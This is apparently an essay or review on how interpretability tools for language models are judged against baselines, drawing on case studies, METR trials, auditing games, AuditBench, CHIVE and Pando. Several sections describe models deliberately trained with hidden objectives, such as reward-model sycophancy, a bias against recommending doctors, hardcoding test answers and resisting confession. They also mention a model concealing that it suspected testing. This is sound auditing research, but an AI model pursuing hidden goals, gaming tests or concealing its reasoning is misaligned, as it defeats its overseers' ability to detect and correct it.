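Olah and Jermyn set out this defence in 2024, a year before the Haiku study. They argue that a summary statistic hides most of the data behind it, so it is safe only when people already understand what it measures. Their example is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same means, standard deviations and correlation but look very different when plotted.

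Olah and Jermyn give an example from their own team, which was testing tanh-regularization, a change to how it trained networks to extract features. The summary statistics looked promising, but when the researchers later inspected the features, they realised that the statistics were misleading. Olah and Jermyn think that some papers in the field make a more respectable version of this mistake by defining a metric, assuming that it tracks the property of interest, and then measuring it with great care. Error bars on such a metric show how precisely it was measured, but not whether it tracks that property.

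This is a serious reply to Casper. An average-case score can steer a field wrong too, if the score rewards something other than understanding.

The second part of the defence is that interpretability researchers may not yet have the right hypotheses to test. In a mature science, an experiment can often decide between a few known theories, and a single number may be enough to separate them. A gravitational-wave experiment, for example, might test general relativity against one named rival. Interpretability researchers still disagree about whether "features" are the right thing to look for. Olah and Jermyn compare them to a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain why the Sun shines. However carefully that physicist tested the available explanations, they would not have included the right one, nuclear fusion. At that stage researchers need rich observations that might suggest a new idea, which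 a single number rarely does.

Olah and Jermyn argue that what they call the signal of structure can show that an observation is real, even when there is no agreed test and the researcher chose which observations to show. Some patterns, they say, are too detailed to be noise or a product of the instrument, so they must reflect something in the object itself, even if nobody yet understands what. Their main example is Hooke's drawings of cells. A flaw in a lens can produce a flare, but not rows of small walled chambers. They say the same of the weights connecting curve detectors in an image classifier, where they think the pattern is beyond dispute even though people can argue about what it means.

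They add that such evidence holds up even if it is cherry-picked. Hooke might have looked at hundreds of dull specimens without mentioning them, but the cells he reported would still have existed.

The arithmetic supports them on this point. The expected number of false successes is

number of attempts × chance of a false success on each attempt

and the 200 unreported attempts were worrying only because the second number was 1 in 100. Suppose instead that a pattern has 100 independent details, and that noise would get each one right half the time. The chance of noise producing the whole pattern is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. After a million secret attempts, it is still only about 1 in 10²⁴. Selection cannot explain a pattern like that. A reader who sees one doesn't need to know how many attempts came before it to conclude that something is there.

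### Structure from somewhere else

Misleading patterns can also come from sources other than noise, as Olah and Jermyn themselves point out using the example of saliency maps. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. The maps can look strikingly detailed, but for some methods most of the detail comes from the original image. A map may show the outline of a dog because there was a dog in the photograph, whatever the network did with it. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2020 study in which researchers set layers of a network to random values and the saliency maps barely changed. Olah and Jermyn conclude that the signal of structure gives no reason to trust saliency maps and that some other argument or experiment is needed, but they do not call the maps worthless.

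The same risk applies to language models. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in them. They had made many comparisons without correcting for the number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to untrained networks. In one demonstration, researchers gave random weights to BERT, an early language model, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier could use the activations to predict this with some success.

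The correlations are an easy case, because a standard correction for multiple comparisons removes them. The classifier is a harder case, because even a network with random weights turns "wonderful" and "terrible" into different lists of numbers. A classifier can learn to tell these lists apart using real information that comes from the words themselves. Other researchers have found that sparse autoencoders also extract apparently interpretable features from random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the model with random weights, which is easy for anyone who has the model, and counting as evidence only what the trained model shows beyond that.

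The words in the prompt, the transcoder, or the people who grouped the features could introduce misleading structure into an attribution graph. We would expect a prompt about Dallas to activate features for Dallas. Even a "Texas" feature could be active because Dallas and Texas occur in the same texts, without the model using it to find the state capital. Unlike a drawing of cells, a tidy graph therefore shows a model and a text together, passed through a second network and then simplified by hand.

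The best Haiku cases are convincing because of the interventions. In the Dallas example, all five swaps produced the matching capital. The word "Constantinople" was not in the prompt, and no way of grouping the features could have made the original model produce it. This detailed pattern has few other plausible explanations, so it meets Olah and Jermyn's standard better than the graph does.

An intervention can show that one route through a network affects a behaviour without showing that it is the only route or the main one. Large networks often contain several routes that can each produce the same behaviour on their own, so researchers can find incompatible explanations that all pass similar tests. Lindsey and colleagues reported a mild example, the shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin.

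### What the defence supports

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) advises people to judge interpretability claim by claim instead of dismissing the whole area. That is also good advice for judging the area's successes. A chosen success gives very different amounts of support to each of the four claims that readers may take from a case study.

A few chosen successes give their strongest support to the mechanism claim. One good case, however hard it was to find, can refute a universal denial. For example, the couplet about the rabbit is enough to refute the claim that language models never choose a rhyme before they reach the end of the line, regardless of how many poems Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote with no sign of planning. But the couplet doesn't show that models usually plan, or that other models do so at all.

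Later work on the same question shows that one example is little evidence of how often models plan. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same first line to a version of Gemma-2-2B, which replied, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it pointed to a later word and suppressing it early removed that word and changed both the next word and at least one word in between. No feature met these conditions. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so the smaller model seems to have improvised. On a set of 60 programming problems, the same model planned in some places and improvised in others, sometimes within one problem.

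Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, described the original evidence as "a small number of persuasive examples" from one closed model, and tested for planning more widely. They took the difference between a model's average activations at the end of lines with one rhyme and at the end of lines with another. They then added this difference to the model's activations at a single token near the end of the first line of a new couplet. They tested ten families of rhymes in 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, generating 1,000 couplets for each test. In most models, the second line switched to the new rhyme about as reliably as the model normally rhymed. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed. For example, one model's line "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues conclude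 that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with 1 billion parameters.

This conclusion may not contradict the result from Gemma-2-2B, because the two teams used different criteria. Nainani and colleagues looked for a feature that represented a particular future word, while Maar and colleagues required only that a change to the rhyming sound carry through to the next line. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the rhyming word from activations at the line break, where Haiku's planned words had appeared, and found that this information emerges there only as models get larger. A small model may carry forward the sound it has to match without yet having selected a word. If so, the Haiku case study was right about Haiku, but its findings apply only partly to other models.

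The poem also shows how case studies can support the discovery claim. Within a year, other teams had used the unexpected hypothesis from the graph to write definitions, build datasets and measure rates. This is how Olah and Jermyn say qualitative work should develop. A low success rate is not a serious objection to a tool used for discovery. If nineteen attempts out of twenty produce nothing useful but the twentieth opens up a new line of research, the tool may be well worth using.

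Lindsey and colleagues claim that a method, like a microscope, should be judged by its discoveries. People value the microscope for the importance of what it revealed, not for the fraction of specimens that turned out to be interesting. For exploration, this is a better standard than an average score. It doesn't suit auditing, where Casper's objection is strongest, because an auditor has to examine whatever model comes along and needs to know how often the tool will miss something.

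The microscope is also a chosen success. People who defend a young field tend to compare it with instruments and sciences that succeeded. Potts, for example, encourages interpretability researchers with a list of subjects that people once considered irrelevant, including number theory before modern encryption and neural networks before the current boom. The list shows that early dismissal can be a mistake, but estimating how often it is one would also require a list of obscure subjects that stayed obscure.

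The defence offers very little support for the uplift and transfer claims. The signal of structure can establish that a pattern is real, but researchers might have found that pattern faster in another way, or only the tool's builders might know how to find it. For example, Maar and colleagues studied planning without cross-layer transcoders because training one takes days on an expensive processor, even for a model of modest size. Their own method needed only averages and subtraction, and it covered 23 models. It was the better tool for measuring how widespread planning is, but no number of graphs from Haiku could have shown that, because the comparison requires someone to try the other method.

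## How would the researchers have fared without the tool?

Most case studies do not compare using the tool with doing without it. The uplift they leave unmeasured is

uplift = P(correct answer | tool) − P(correct answer | no tool)

where P(correct answer | tool) is the probability that people reach the correct answer when they have the tool. Both probabilities must describe the same people, or equally skilled ones, working on the same problems for the same time and with the same access to the model and its training data. Karvonen and colleagues score interpretability tools in this way, with AI systems in place of people.

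Suppose a team solves 9 of 10 problems with its tool and would have solved 8 of the 10 without it. The uplift is 10 percentage points. The team can publish nine true success stories, but at least seven of them describe problems it would have solved anyway, because it would have failed on only two of the ten without the tool.

Now suppose another team solves only 3 of 10 harder problems with its tool, and nobody could have solved any of them without it. That team has only three successes to report, but the tool raised its success rate by 30 percentage points. A reader who compared the two tools by counting successes would choose the other one, even though it helped less.

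A tool with a small uplift may still save time. If the team solves each problem in a day with the tool and in a week without it, the tool is valuable even though the success rates are close. The formula doesn't capture this unless the time limit is short, so a good comparison also records how long people take.

People can also disagree about what "the same access" means. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Sam Marks, whose team trained the model with a hidden goal, wants researchers to show that their methods beat ordinary ones "in a fair fight", on a task whose goal doesn't mention interpretability. "Make this model more honest" qualifies, but "Find the circuit for this behaviour" doesn't, because only an interpretability method could do it. In a fair fight, the ordinary methods get the same model and data as the new one. In what Marks calls a "no holds barred"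 comparison, they can also use anything else that works, such as newly collected data.

Marks thinks fair fights are enough for now, even on toy problems, because an insight that lets people do something nobody else can do is unlikely to be an illusion. That standard is reasonable for research, but a company deciding whether to pay for a tool needs the harder comparison, because its engineers can also collect more data.

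### Other explanations of a success

Marks's own work shows how easily researchers can overlook a simpler method. Marks and colleagues wanted to train a classifier to recognise people's professions from short biographies without relying on gender, but in their training examples gender and profession always went together. Their technique, SHIFT, found units in a language model that seemed related to gender and switched them off. They compared it with the only reasonable alternative they could think of. Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies before training the classifier worked about as well. Marks will worry that SHIFT is just "fancy token deletion" until somebody finds a task on which SHIFT succeeds and deleting words fails.

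That team did run a baseline, and it still missed the best one. A case study with no baseline leaves more possibilities open.

Somebody could have guessed the answer without the tool. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers traced a model's replies in the wrong language to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. The researchers found these examples after the tool's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. An engineer without the tool might have suspected mismatched languages in the training data, and could have checked with a program that identifies the language of each prompt and reply.

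The researchers might also have learned enough by asking the model a few questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used their tool to detect when Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested but didn't say so. They acknowledge that asking the model afterwards might work too, but give two reasons for preferring the tool. A model asked later can use the whole conversation to reach a conclusion it hadn't reached at the time, and a deceptive model might lie. These are good reasons to expect the tool to help, especially with a deceptive model, but we can't infer from them how much it helps.

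A team that has spent months building a tool will probably also study the model for longer than a person who tries a few prompts, and that extra effort may explain some of what it finds. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind were training classifiers to detect harmful requests when their SAEs helped them notice a flaw in the data. The harmful and harmless prompts differed in trivial ways that a classifier could exploit, such as whether they ended in brackets. The researchers count this as a success for SAEs, but they think they could plausibly have found the flaw without them, given more time. To separate the effect of the tool from that of the extra effort, somebody would have to give the person trying prompts just as long to study the model.

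DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends "method minimalism", in which researchers start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and move to complex ones only after these have failed. A team that works in this order and reports the failures gives its readers a baseline with little extra work. The baseline is only partial, because the team might try prompts for just an afternoon before spending a month on its own tool.

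### Is the hypothesis the hard part?

Lindsey and colleagues argue that forming a hypothesis is often harder than testing it, which is a reply to some of these objections. They expect forming hypotheses to get even harder as models become more capable. They add that even when the broad idea is easy to guess, a researcher must also guess the details to have a complete hypothesis to test. They exclude details that a computer could find by trying every possibility, such as the layer where a computation happens. The "say a capital" features in the Dallas example are the kind of detail they mean.

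A classifier that detects planned rhymes is easy to design once somebody has reported the planning, but that is little evidence of what people would have tried before the report. This is a strong answer to the objection that a simpler method would have been enough. A fair baseline needs people who don't already know what the tool found.

The reply is weaker against the objection that the answer was guessable, because the main evidence that these mechanisms were hard to guess is the team's own surprise. The team admits that it did not test this by writing down its guesses before opening each graph (preregistration) or by having a judge compare the guesses with the findings without knowing which were which (blinding).

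Three researchers could each spend ten minutes writing down five possible mechanisms before they look at a graph. If they did this for ten case studies and the mechanism was on somebody's list in seven, the tool would have supplied an unexpected hypothesis in three. In the other seven, it would have helped at most by picking the right guess from the list. The three cases would be better evidence of discovery than ten statements that the researchers felt surprised.

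How hard it is to form a hypothesis also depends on what help researchers have. Lindsey and colleagues expect simpler methods to keep making substantial contributions, especially if AI systems propose the hypotheses and test them automatically. An AI system that can easily generate and test a hundred guesses does not need its first guess to be good. Researchers can therefore do better without the tool as AI assistants improve, and an advantage that was real in early 2025 may shrink.

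### An auditing game for human teams

Marks and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a secret goal, getting high scores from reward models, and then challenged teams of human researchers to uncover it in an auditing game.

The invented documents in the training data listed 52 biases of reward models. Some were harmless, such as the preference for chocolate, but others were dangerous, such as a bias against telling people to see a doctor. Marks and colleagues trained the model to act on 47 of the 52. A team that noticed the preference for chocolate still had to work out what connected it to the model's other odd habits.

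A game like this avoids two weaknesses of a case study. The organisers know the correct answer, so nobody has to trust the investigators' opinion of their own explanation. The investigators also can't choose a problem that suits their tool.

A game played by several teams can also measure how much a tool helps, if the organisers give the tool to only some of the teams, but it needs enough teams. Suppose four teams play, three that can look inside the model and one that cannot, and only the team without access fails. This is weak evidence that access helped, because if access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team without access.

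The result would be still harder to interpret if the excluded team also lacked the training data. In this game, the data contain documents that describe the biases, so a team can find the biases without examining the model's internals. Marks reports that semantic search, which looks for passages by meaning instead of exact wording, was a good baseline in the auditing game. Techniques based on SAEs had at first seemed to be the best available. A team with both the internals and the data might therefore owe its success to the data. To separate the effects of the two, the organisers would need teams with only the internals, only the data, both, and neither.

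Even that design would have a problem, because an SAE also learns from data. When AI agents replayed the game, they could succeed with an SAE trained on the invented documents but failed with one that wasn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that SAEs may essentially be a complicated form of semantic search. A team whose SAE was trained on the documents has some access to the training data even without the files.

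Marks concludes from strong baselines like this one that the task was easier than it looked, which makes the tool's success on it less impressive, and that tasks on which interpretability beats the alternatives are rarer than people had thought. But searching the data might find nothing if a model acquired a goal that no document described, and a tool that examined the model's internals could then have a much larger advantage.

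More teams would make the comparison clearer, and a dramatic difference doesn't require very many. If three teams with a tool all succeed and three without it all fail, chance would produce that split of three successes and three failures only one time in 20. Small differences are much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 80% to 90%, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent attempts needed in each group is roughly

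n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

Nobody is likely to assemble nearly 400 teams of experts. Anthropic says that recruiting enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful results is near-impossible, and that auditors differ in skill. Auditors also can't repeat a game, because they know the answer after the first attempt. AI agents can replay a game as often as researchers like, and *AuditBench* (2026) uses them to compare tools on 56 models with planted behaviours.

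Researchers who publish case studies without a baseline can fairly say in their defence that they can't repeat the same investigation without the tool. Once Lindsey and colleagues had seen the graph for the rabbit couplet, they could not forget it and start again. But they could have tossed a coin for each problem to decide whether to use the tool on it.

### How experienced programmers misjudged their tools

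METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used a coin toss in this way to study AI tools for programmers. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and reported how long each took. Many used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

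The researchers calculated the effect as

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

and adjusted it for the predicted difficulty of the tasks. A negative number means that AI saved time. They compared the result with the developers' own estimates, and with forecasts from outside experts who had read a detailed description of the study:

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
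|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

For a job that took 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut the time to 80 minutes. It actually took 119. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown was 2% to 39%, but even at 2%, the developers' estimate would be off by 22 percentage points and in the wrong direction.

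The developers could generally tell which tasks would take longer. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. But they misjudged how AI affected those times. One likely reason is that a developer does each task only once, so they never see how long it would have taken under the other condition. Similarly, a team that writes up an interpretability case study doesn't see how the same work would have gone without the tool.

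Screen recordings suggest where the time went. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, and people may mistake easier work for faster work. Lindsey and colleagues write that they were struck by "how pleasant the process of graph tracing can be", which may be a good reason to use attribution graphs but doesn't show that the graphs made the work faster.

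Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from the slowdown, because the developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects were large and had high standards, and the AI tools dated from the first half of 2025. The study shows that skilled people can use a tool for many hours and still be wrong about whether it saved them time, but not that interpretability tools slow researchers down or that newer AI tools slow programmers down.

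METR's later work suggests that the slowdown finding is out of date, but it has not produced a reliable new estimate. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, including 10 from the original study, and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Among the returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks AI probably saved more time than estimated, because some developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

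This selection left some of the tool's best cases out of METR's trial, whereas published case studies tend to leave out the worst. An interpretability team using METR's method would have to guard against both problems. It could ask outsiders to supply 40 puzzling behaviours with known causes, flip a coin for each one to decide whether the team may use its tool, and report all 40 results.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how much they thought AI helped them. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of its effect on value were that it made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase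 in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

In the 2025 trial, the measured time was about 1.5 times what the developers believed (119 ÷ 80). If tool builders misjudged their own time by as much, a tool they said saved a third of the time on each investigation would save none. The same error would matter little to Lindsey and colleagues' claim, which compares one to two hours of reading a graph with starting a research project from scratch. Their claim depends much more on whether a new research project is the right comparison. If a colleague could have found the same answer by editing prompts for an afternoon, most of the apparent saving comes from the choice of baseline, however accurately the team remembers its hours.

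## What happened when the tools were compared with a baseline?

People can't redo an investigation from scratch once they know the answer, so most comparisons from 2025 and 2026 use investigator agents, AI systems that examine another model on their own with the tools researchers give them. Anthropic explains that researchers can start many agents from the same state and measure whether access to a tool raises their average performance.

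These experiments measure uplift for agents, which could be higher or lower than uplift for people. Anthropic says its agents sometimes struggle in ways a person wouldn't, such as keeping track of a long investigation, and that this limits what it can conclude about which tools would help human auditors. An agent that loses track will get little from a tool whose clues take hours to piece together. It also has no experience with the tool, whereas the builders may have used it for months. But an agent will read thousands of feature descriptions, which few people would have the patience to do.

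### Replaying the hidden-goal game

In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an investigator agent had played the auditing game built around Marks and colleagues' model. Three of four human teams had found the model's hidden goal. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time under what Anthropic calls realistic conditions. Because it tended to fixate on early hypotheses, the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings in an outer loop, which raised the success rate to 42%.

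Extra attempts alone could account for a rise of that size. If each agent has an independent 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.13)⁴ ≈ 0.43

although somebody still has to recognise which of the four is right. A fair comparison between tools therefore gives each one the same number of attempts.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were key to winning the game. This is evidence that they helped with a problem whose answer was known. But Anthropic tested only one target model and had also used the game to develop the agent, so the results may not hold for other models. The SAE also had an advantage because it had been trained on the invented documents.

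Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed that last advantage when they repeated the game in 2026. They trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on general text without the documents, and built a new agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also varied how much of the target's training data the agent could search:

| Training data the agent could search | Did the NLA help? | Did the SAE help? |
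|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No |
| Early training text only, including the invented documents | No | No |
| All of it | Yes | No |

In the middle case, the agent often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately, so the NLA was close to a distraction. Agents that could search all the data did worse than agents with only the early text, seemingly because they assumed that the problem came from later training and mostly searched the data from that stage. Part of the NLA's uplift in the last case therefore came from compensating for a poor search strategy, and an agent that searched better would have gained less.

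Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also made two choices that favoured their tool. They read activations from just before the model's midpoint, where Lindsey and colleagues had already located features for the reward-model biases. NLAs trained on a later layer did not reveal the general concept, and an auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to pick. They also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. Both choices are reasonable, but a comparison run by a tool's builders depends partly on what the builders know and decide.

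### AuditBench: 56 models instead of one

*AuditBench* runs the test on 14 hidden behaviours, including flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained each behaviour into four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, for a total of 56 models. Two copies learned from chats that demonstrated the behaviour and two from invented documents that described it. One copy in each pair then received mild training against confessing, and the other received stronger training that also penalised confessions.

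The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also has one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must submit up to ten guesses, and it succeeds if an AI judge finds that any of them describes the hidden behaviour. The agent investigates each of the 56 models 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

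With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs, or about 37% according to the *AuditBench* blog post. The best tools were all black-box:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Black-box sampling tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
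| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. In the second method, the target writes what a user might say next, and in prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply. These unusual formats may draw out information that a model has learned to hide as an assistant. The helper model writes many varied prompts for the method, runs them and gives the agent the results. Nearly all the uplift came from the helper model, since the same methods gave none when the agent wrote its own prompts.

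White-box tools, which read or change a model's internals, did less well. *AuditBench* tested five. Besides SAEs, there were activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and the logit lens, which shows which words a middle layer already favours. The other two were forms of steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the activations. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

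| How the target learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Average change with a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Mild | +6.7 points |
| Chats | Mild | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Strong | −3.5 points |
| Chats | Strong | −3.8 points |

These changes nearly cancel out across the four types, so the average effect is less than half a percentage point in either direction. A team that tested its tool only on the first type would have reported a clear success.

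### A good case study from a weak tool

The *AuditBench* paper includes a small case study of one of its 56 models, which expresses scepticism about AI regulation when users discuss specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The SAE showed features related to AI governance and to criticism of government, so the agent asked the model about AI policy and found that it was biased against regulation of AI in particular.

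On this model, the uplift is 44 percentage points, but *AuditBench* finds that SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. Someone who read only this example would therefore overestimate how useful SAEs are to auditors. Other tools also did better on this model. Activation oracles led the agent to the answer in 14 of 16 runs, and two of the helper-assisted black-box tools did so in 15.

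Luck may also have contributed. If the SAE made no difference, a split of 8 successes to 1 in its favour would occur roughly once in 130 comparisons. The researchers tried the SAE on 56 models, so the probability of getting at least one such result by chance could be up to about a third. The relevance of the features makes luck a less likely explanation. However, this model was one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools, so it was not an independent test.

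The example supports the discovery claim, because the SAE gave the agent a useful clue. It also shows that a tool with almost no average uplift can produce a good case study, even when the researchers report honestly and publish the average too.

### Why evidence did not become answers

A tool's output often contained evidence of the hidden behaviour, but the agent still failed to identify the behaviour. *AuditBench* calls this the tool-to-agent gap. To look for it, the researchers had an AI judge check each tool's output without an investigator agent, then compared the judge's results with the agent's. They identify three causes.

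Agents underused good tools. When they had text completion without the helper, they never tried it in two-thirds of runs.

Noisy tools also misled the agents. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents spent their time investigating these false confessions. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and missed behaviours they would normally have found.

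In other cases, the agent saw the right clue but didn't understand it. One model cheated at programming problems by hardcoding the test answers. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for hardcoded answers.

Builders can partly defend their tools by pointing to this gap, since the people who made an SAE might have understood that clue at once. But the gap also makes their case studies a poor guide to how well other users would do. The *AuditBench* researchers had to filter their SAE and activation-oracle outputs several times before an agent could use them at all.

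### CHIVE: behaviours that nobody planted

Every behaviour in *AuditBench* is there because somebody trained it in. Karvonen and colleagues tested interpretability tools on behaviours that arose by themselves. They found these with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated process with four steps:

1. **Sample.** CHIVE collects 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
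2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures whether the behaviour has become more or less common. It usually tries 10 to 15 edits.
4. **Verify.** AI judges score how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", and when the agent changed this to "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy.

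The agents' explanations could be wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits to decide which claims are true. For each edit, they write a claim that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they leave out claims where the change fell in between. The false claims are plausible because each describes an edit that the investigating agent thought worth trying.

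A second AI system, the predictor, then reads the original conversation and one claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In the transcript-only baseline, it sees nothing else. In the other conditions, it can also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because each had done well in earlier auditing games. They don't let the predictor edit the prompt or the activations, because it could then run the experiment instead of predicting the result.

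The score is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, three different predictors scored as follows:

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
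| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool beat the baseline with any predictor, and two tools made Gemini much worse. Karvonen and colleagues tried to overturn this result by allowing more tool calls, testing other target models, and leaving Claude Fable 5 running overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but they still found no improvement over the baseline.

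### Why the tools did not help

The tools changed the predictor's answer on 8% to 16% of claims, depending on the tool. Some of these changes were improvements. In one conversation, Gemma wrongly explained a snippet of code as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising it. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Gemma had memorised the association between the snippet and this trick, and the predictor correctly concluded that Gemma would still make the error without the surrounding code.

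Other outputs were convincing but false. A user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it was the default setting for an unrelated tool, and the behaviour disappeared when the investigating agent changed the default. The NLA's descriptions suggested instead that the model was thinking of famous streamers, of whom xqc is one. The predictor had got this right from the transcript alone, but it changed its answer when given the NLA's descriptions.

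Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the tools' outputs describe what is in the activations but not what causes what. In only three of the 479 true claims, an AI judge found an NLA description that explicitly connected the edited part of the prompt to the behaviour. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but most repeated what the predictor could already read. Adding the clues to its transcript-only estimates improved the score by just 0.001.

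The researchers also ran a baseline to test the defence that interpretability tools are mainly for suggesting hypotheses. They described the behaviours in four case studies from the NLA paper, including the replies in the wrong language, without giving the causes. They then asked two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, for their five best guesses at each cause, with ten attempts per model. For every behaviour, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts, and often put it first.

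This is direct evidence that some of the published discoveries were guessable. The evidence is weaker because the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, and the models may have read about the rhyming couplet in the earlier Haiku study. The guesses also start from a behaviour that somebody has already noticed. Karvonen and colleagues accept that a tool can still be valuable for scanning many transcripts for something odd.

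### Pando: better tools or better questions?

An agent with a white-box tool might succeed only because the behaviour was easy to uncover by asking the model about it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) called this the elicitation confounder and built a test to remove it. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using secret rules. Each input lists ten facts, and each rule depends on one to four of them. A third of the copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third to give a confident explanation based on the wrong facts, and the rest learned no explanation.

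An AI system then sees ten inputs with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and must predict the decisions on the other 90 inputs. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can help:

best accuracy with the tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information the tool's output adds about the model's decision when the predictor already has the ten examples, the model's own explanation and the new input. If I is 0.02 nats (a unit of information), the uplift is at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If the output only repeats the model's own explanation, I and the uplift are both zero.

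The average accuracies, each with a margin of error of about two points, were:

| Extra information | No explanation | Truthful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Asking the model why | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

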